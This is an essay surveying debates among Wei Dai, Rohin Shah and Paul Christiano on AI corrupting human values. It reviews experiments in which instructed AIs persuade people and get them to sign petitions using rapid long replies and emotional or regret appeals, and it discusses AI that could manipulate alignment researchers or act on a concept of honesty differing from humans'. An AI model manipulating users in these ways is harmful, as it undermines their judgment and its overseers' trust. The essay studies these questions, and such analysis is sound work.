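| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

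Dai had predicted that people's ordinary defences would hold up much better against human persuaders than against AI. The results support him that they hold up better against humans, but don't suggest that AI has found a hidden weakness in people's minds. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage seems to come mostly from giving people more information faster, and a reasonable person should respond to information. But someone who receives 300 words of argument every few moments has little chance to check them.

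Under one of Christiano's measures, a messaging service could limit the length and speed of an AI's replies by default. Judging by the slowed-down AI, this might make it only about as persuasive as a very good human debater. It would still be very persuasive, and it could talk to far more people at once than a debater can. A campaign that benefits from fast AI wouldn't adopt the limit voluntarily, so the service or a law would have to impose it.

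Dai was worried about more than opinions, since corrupted values do harm when people act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to talk with an AI for about seven minutes. For most of them, the AI argued for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

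The AIs that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, opinion change correlated strongly with how much people said they had learned (0.87), but signing did not (−0.15). The researchers also tried eight strategies. An AI that concentrated on facts about the issue raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. An AI that could mix all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel later, raised it by 23.7 points.

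These results suggest that Shah's confidence in explicit reasoning is better founded for opinions than for actions. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Many of them may have done something they had long meant to do, which isn't corruption. Signing also takes little effort, and the participants were paid to talk to the AI. Outside a paid survey, getting people to have such a conversation may be harder than persuading them during it.

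Neither experiment shows that AI changed anyone's values. Suppose a woman wants fewer children to grow up poor, and an AI gives her figures that turn her against a limit on child benefits. Her opinion of the policy has changed but her aim hasn't, and she may be grateful for the figures. The policy ratings also come from just after the conversation, so they don't show how long a new opinion lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite some earlier findings closer to Dai's concern, in which AI changed people's moral stance.

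The same persuasive ability can also improve people's judgment. Researchers have used AI to persuade people both to adopt conspiracy theories and to abandon them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which talking with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracies. So a lasting change isn't necessarily a corruption, and no one can tell whether it is from an agreement score or a signature.

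The AIs in the persuasion experiments were also instructed to persuade, so they resemble a rival's AI more than a user's own assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, looks at the harm an assistant might do without such instructions. Its criteria cover assistants that give confident moral verdicts or tell users what they should value, "rather than helping user clarify own values", and assistants that accept a user's doubtful beliefs without challenge. Christiano wanted AIs that are good at clarifying values, and developers could use criteria like these to detect when an assistant is doing the opposite. But if an assistant tells a man that his brother is a bad person, the conversation doesn't show whether he still thinks so a year later.

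A better test would have the same AI argue for a moral position with one group and against it with another. Months later, after both groups had heard the other side and talked it over with friends, researchers would ask them again. If the groups still held opposite views and stood by them, their values would depend on which side the AI had argued to them, as Dai fears. If their views had converged, ordinary reflection would be protecting them, as Shah expects. Christiano's plan to align AI with its users first would look even safer if a simple measure, such as slower replies or an assistant that points out missing counterarguments, removed most of the difference between the groups.

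## Does AI speed up technology more than philosophy?

Christiano's plan to deal with human failings later, with AI's help, depends on that help arriving in time. Dai's third idea is a reason to doubt that it will, since AI might bring new weapons and temptations before it gives people the judgment to handle them.

A reader's comment had prompted Dai's example of an obedient AI that excels only at designing nuclear weapons. The same reader pointed out that a better-balanced design might not help for long, because an AI that serves its user would soon acquire whatever skills the user wanted. Dai agreed and suggested building AIs that are especially good at reaching agreements with each other, so that they could rule out nuclear weapons before anyone had an AI that was good at making them. But he wondered whether a corrigible AI's user could always override such an agreement. If all else failed,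 he wrote, the only remedy might be to stop developing AI.

Real AI is less lopsided than this, so it matters what "speeds up more" means. Here are some invented numbers for how far each field advances in ten years:

| Invented case | Technology | Philosophy | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| AI triples both | 30 | 6 | 24 | 5 |
| AI favours technology | 30 | 3 | 27 | 10 |
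| AI favours philosophy | 30 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

The gap between technological and philosophical progress grows in every case with AI, even when AI speeds up philosophy more. So a wider gap doesn't show that AI speeds up technology more than philosophy, but a rise in the ratio of technological to philosophical progress would.

The ratio of the two speeds determines how far philosophy has advanced when a given invention arrives. Suppose a dangerous machine becomes possible once technology has advanced by 30 units. Without AI, that takes thirty years, and philosophy advances by 6 units. If AI triples both speeds, the machine arrives after ten years, and philosophy has still advanced by 6. If AI multiplies technology's speed by twice as much as philosophy's, philosophy has advanced by only 3 when the machine arrives. Dai's claim is mainly about the ratio, but tripling both speeds isn't harmless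 either, because voters, courts and parents would have ten years to adjust instead of thirty, and AI may not help them adjust any faster.

### Five ways to get philosophy right

In February 2019, Dai and Shah argued about whether AI speeds up technology more than philosophy, under a post that began as a comment on Richard Ngo's list of six arguments for taking AI safety seriously. One of those arguments was that perhaps nobody stays careful and well-meaning when given enough power in a strange enough situation. Ngo credited Dai's ideas as the main inspiration for that argument, but later stopped counting it as an AI safety problem.

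Dai commented that the list left out an argument he had been making for years. A good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. He reposted the comment as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), which describes five ways in which AI could still go well:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
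2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. They program this into the AI, which then solves the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulated people to solve the problems.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before humanity settles space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI.
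5. AIs are corrigible, and enough users care about philosophy. The AIs keep those users safe and get them a fair share of the universe until someone solves the problems, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

Dai thought of the first three himself, and other people added the last two. He expected something to go wrong on any of these routes. His writing on human safety problems was partly a response to the fifth, which requires AI to protect its users' values from corruption for a very long time.

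One commenter distrusted arguments that depend on a complete list of the ways something can happen. The commenter recalled that the Soviet Union rejected an approach to particle physics for years because of a mathematical flaw that seemed unavoidable. That approach later produced the most precise theory in physics, though its mathematics is still inconsistent. The commenter suggested that AI safety might likewise succeed with its philosophical foundations unfinished. Dai answered that his list held only the ways he and others had come up with, but that every plausible approach looking difficult is some evidence that the problem is hard. He also granted a significant chance of getting lucky, if a fairly good future turned out not to need much philosophy.

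### The exchange with Shah

Shah was most optimistic about the fifth way, and wrote in his draft opinion for the newsletter that it would "just work". He asked why a corrigible AI and its overseer couldn't solve metaphilosophy together. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much with it either.

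Shah argued that if metaphilosophy is simply too hard for AI to help with, that is true whether or not people work on it now, so it's no reason to start. He also saw no argument that AI would fail only because people had neglected the subject, since they could tell the AI that they cared about metaphilosophy and had been busy with something more urgent.

Shah had previously agreed that AI would speed up technology more than philosophy, but now suspected he had been thinking of a different claim, that technology will advance faster than philosophy. He said what matters is whether AI makes the gap between them grow faster than it otherwise would. The invented numbers show that even this wording is too weak, because the gap also grows faster when AI triples both speeds, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Shah predicted that AI would make no relative difference, so he and Dai disagreed about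 the ratio.

Dai's main argument was that technology can be tested more easily than philosophy. An engineer who uses AI to design batteries can build or simulate a design to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test for a theory of justice. Developers can therefore push AI much harder on technology without it going "off the rails". Dai also expected them to spend more on technical ability because the market pays more for it, as it already does for human workers.

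Shah answered that experiments are slow and give very little data, while a lot of philosophical writing is on the internet, so philosophy might be easier to automate than technology. He admitted that this was a just-so story. His real reason was that he expected developers to produce AI by a process similar to the one that produced humans, which would give it a similar mix of abilities. He added that philosophy might even gain more, because humans are only just capable of it, which leaves more room for improvement. Dai pointed out that there are probably at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophical ones. Shah replied that people already put more effort into technology, so this would only continue the existing imbalance.

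Shah accepted the point about experiments where machine learning works on a problem directly, but not about cases where AI has to work through human reasoning, as in iterated amplification. He removed his optimism from the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it. Dai accepted that AI might pick up philosophical ability without anyone planning it, since humans did so for reasons nobody understands. But he thought it risky to rely on this, and Shah called that a strong argument. Dai also asked how anyone would know whether an AI that seemed good at philosophy was really helping.

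### What a machine might fail to copy

Dai also told Shah that the most obvious way of using machine learning for philosophy was risky. He explained why in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which links back to the 2018 post. He describes philosophy there as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It is very slow but may work on any kind of question. It also lets people notice when a situation is strange and feel confused, whereas a machine-learning system would just give an answer.

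From the outside, philosophy looks like an endless debate. In mathematics, a proof settles the matter, perhaps after another round or two of fixing mistakes, which puts mathematics low in the polynomial hierarchy. In philosophy, any fixed number of rounds may be too few. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can keep changing its printed answer. The computer has solved a problem once it prints the right answer and never changes it again, but a person watching can't tell when that has happened, because the answer could still change.

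Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **Propose:** people come up with new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **Evaluate:** they judge the ideas and arguments they already have.
- **Update:** past arguments change a hidden state of mind, which affects how people propose and evaluate from then on.

For example, a man reads a book about the suffering of farm animals and rejects its conclusion. A year later he notices cruelty he would once have overlooked, and he writes an article attacking a defence of farming he used to find convincing. An AI can learn from the article, but no text records how the book changed him, and he may not be able to describe the change himself.

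A machine could learn only how people evaluate arguments, and then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thought this had some chance of working. But the search could turn up adversarial examples, arguments that score well because they exploit a flaw in the learned model. He also couldn't see how anyone could be confident that it was safe to leave out the other two parts, proposing arguments and the hidden state. He thought there was too little data to learn the first, and that the second might be impossible to learn because nobody can observe it.

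A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and checking them against each other and against human reasoning they hadn't learned from. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, the commenter argued, people could start to trust them. Dai replied that the models might all fail on some class of philosophical problem that nobody has discovered yet, so nobody would know to test for it. He thought it much less risky to put excellent researchers and philosophers in a safe, productive place with no time pressure.

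### Mathematics and philosophy in 2026

If Dai's argument is right, AI should do especially well at mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). All three proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

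Nothing like Lean exists for philosophy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), the best recent assessment of AI's philosophical reasoning, tested whether AI can tell a good objection from a bad one, without trying to determine which philosophical views are right. The researchers collected 951 objections to positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects, and human experts rated each one on several scales, such as how central its target was and how successfully it attacked it. The researchers then compared models' ratings with the experts' ratings.

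One position in the dataset is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters gave this almost no credit, because reporting a belief about what someone ought to do isn't a moral claim. They gave nearly full marks to the objection that the second premise contains the moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 mistakenly rated the strength of the first objection at 0.9 out of 1.

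Cooper and colleagues found that more generally capable models were better at judging objections. This fits Shah's expectation that philosophical skill will improve along with everything else. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help. That fits Dai's view better, because such models have improved rapidly at mathematics and coding, where developers can check the answers.

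The models date from 2025, so they are well behind the ones that proved the 2026 theorems. The ranking also compares them mainly with one person's ratings. And a model could do well without understanding the arguments, because the long objections the researchers wrote were nearly always strong, while the AI-written ones were disproportionately weak.

The dataset tests only the second part of Dai's model, evaluating arguments. A contest announced in *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) tests whether AI can also propose them. Entrants submitted essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how they made it. Philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge the essays, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

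Philosophy journals are already receiving AI-written papers. In the Daily Nous discussion *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Graham Harman described refereeing an article in which at least half the sentences were little more than lists. Such reports are a biased sample, because a referee may not notice that a good paper was written by AI. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wants journals to reject AI-written work. He argues, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous's *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), that expert authorship is evidence that a text's view is worth considering. Mathematicians don't need such evidence for a proof in Lean, because the computer checks it regardless of who wrote it.

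So the contrast between the two fields doesn't prove that AI speeds up philosophy less. Proving that would require knowing how fast philosophy advances without AI, and there is no agreed measure of that either. The definition of philosophy may also hide progress. One commenter on Dai's later work suggested that a field counts as philosophy only while people lack clear criteria for success in it. If AI found a method that settled what consciousness is, people might start calling the subject a science and not count the result as progress in philosophy.

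But the lack of a measure can slow philosophy down, because developers find it hard to train an ability they can't score. It also makes progress harder to use. If an AI produces the correct theory of which animals are conscious along with nine equally persuasive wrong ones, the correct theory won't help any animals until people can tell which it is.

Researchers could test part of this by using arguments whose flaws philosophers now agree on. Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples that most of them accepted. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge.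 Researchers could train models only on texts written before 1963 and see whether the models find the flaw in the definition. Success would show that AI can do philosophy on questions where philosophers eventually agree, but Dai is more worried about questions on which they never have.

### Is there a right way to do philosophy?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is a science that differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, if so, AI able to automate science could also automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems at once. The author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, and quotes Dai's view that people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy. On that view, it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well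 for both. A commenter added that people expect AI to automate science because science has clear feedback, and that calling philosophy a science doesn't give philosophy clear feedback.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), accepts that people generally can't verify philosophical answers but is more hopeful. One reason is that philosophy needs no contact with the physical world, so AI could do it quickly. But this also means that no experiment will stop an AI from building on an early mistake. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that humans presumably know some things about philosophy, and that AI could plausibly mimic whatever makes that possible. Dai's hidden state is a reason to think that mimicking it could be hard.

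Dai had been trying to interest more people in the problem for years. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he described the views of four people he had talked to, which he didn't find reassuring. One expected to leave philosophy to uploaded human minds. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy, but was too busy to write it up. A third thought about metaphilosophy only in the background, and a fourth considered it important but was better suited to working on intent alignment.

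A commenter on that post objected that there may be no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people may be making things up according to their temperament and surroundings. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. Another commenter thought that, if true, it would make the work more urgent. A capable AI might discover the right method if there is one, but otherwise people need to decide which methods they endorse before they hand questions over to AI.

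Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, takes this possibility seriously in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He wants AI to extend human concepts to new situations in ways that people would endorse on reflection, whether or not those ways are objectively correct. He expects advanced AI to become capable of this eventually, but his main worry is that it may not be disposed to do it. For example, an AI might know how people would extend their concept of honesty and still act on a different one.

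Carlsmith doesn't think that people need to solve metaphilosophy now. Like Christiano, he would first build AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, and then use it to work on the harder questions. Recognizing that an AI shouldn't kill everyone doesn't require subtle philosophy. But he worries that people can't put off the problem of manipulation, because the AIs that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. An AI also can't always ask people what counts as manipulation, since the wording of the question might determine their answer. Dai raised much the same problem in 2018.

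Dai replied that human feedback on philosophy is slow, expensive and not ultimately trustworthy, and that an AI might look competent while missing important parts of human philosophy. He also asked whose philosophy the AI should learn, since people disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. He disliked both imposing one tradition on everyone and copying every tradition.

In 2026 Wei Dai discussed with Forethought, a research group, whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. In his reply to Carlsmith, he feared it would be too late to stop by the time AI was better than people at most things but still bad at philosophy. He later saw one narrow way out, in which the AIs themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy, understand why that is dangerous, and support a pause. He expected them to lack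 this strategic competence by default too, but thought it might be somewhat easier to fix.
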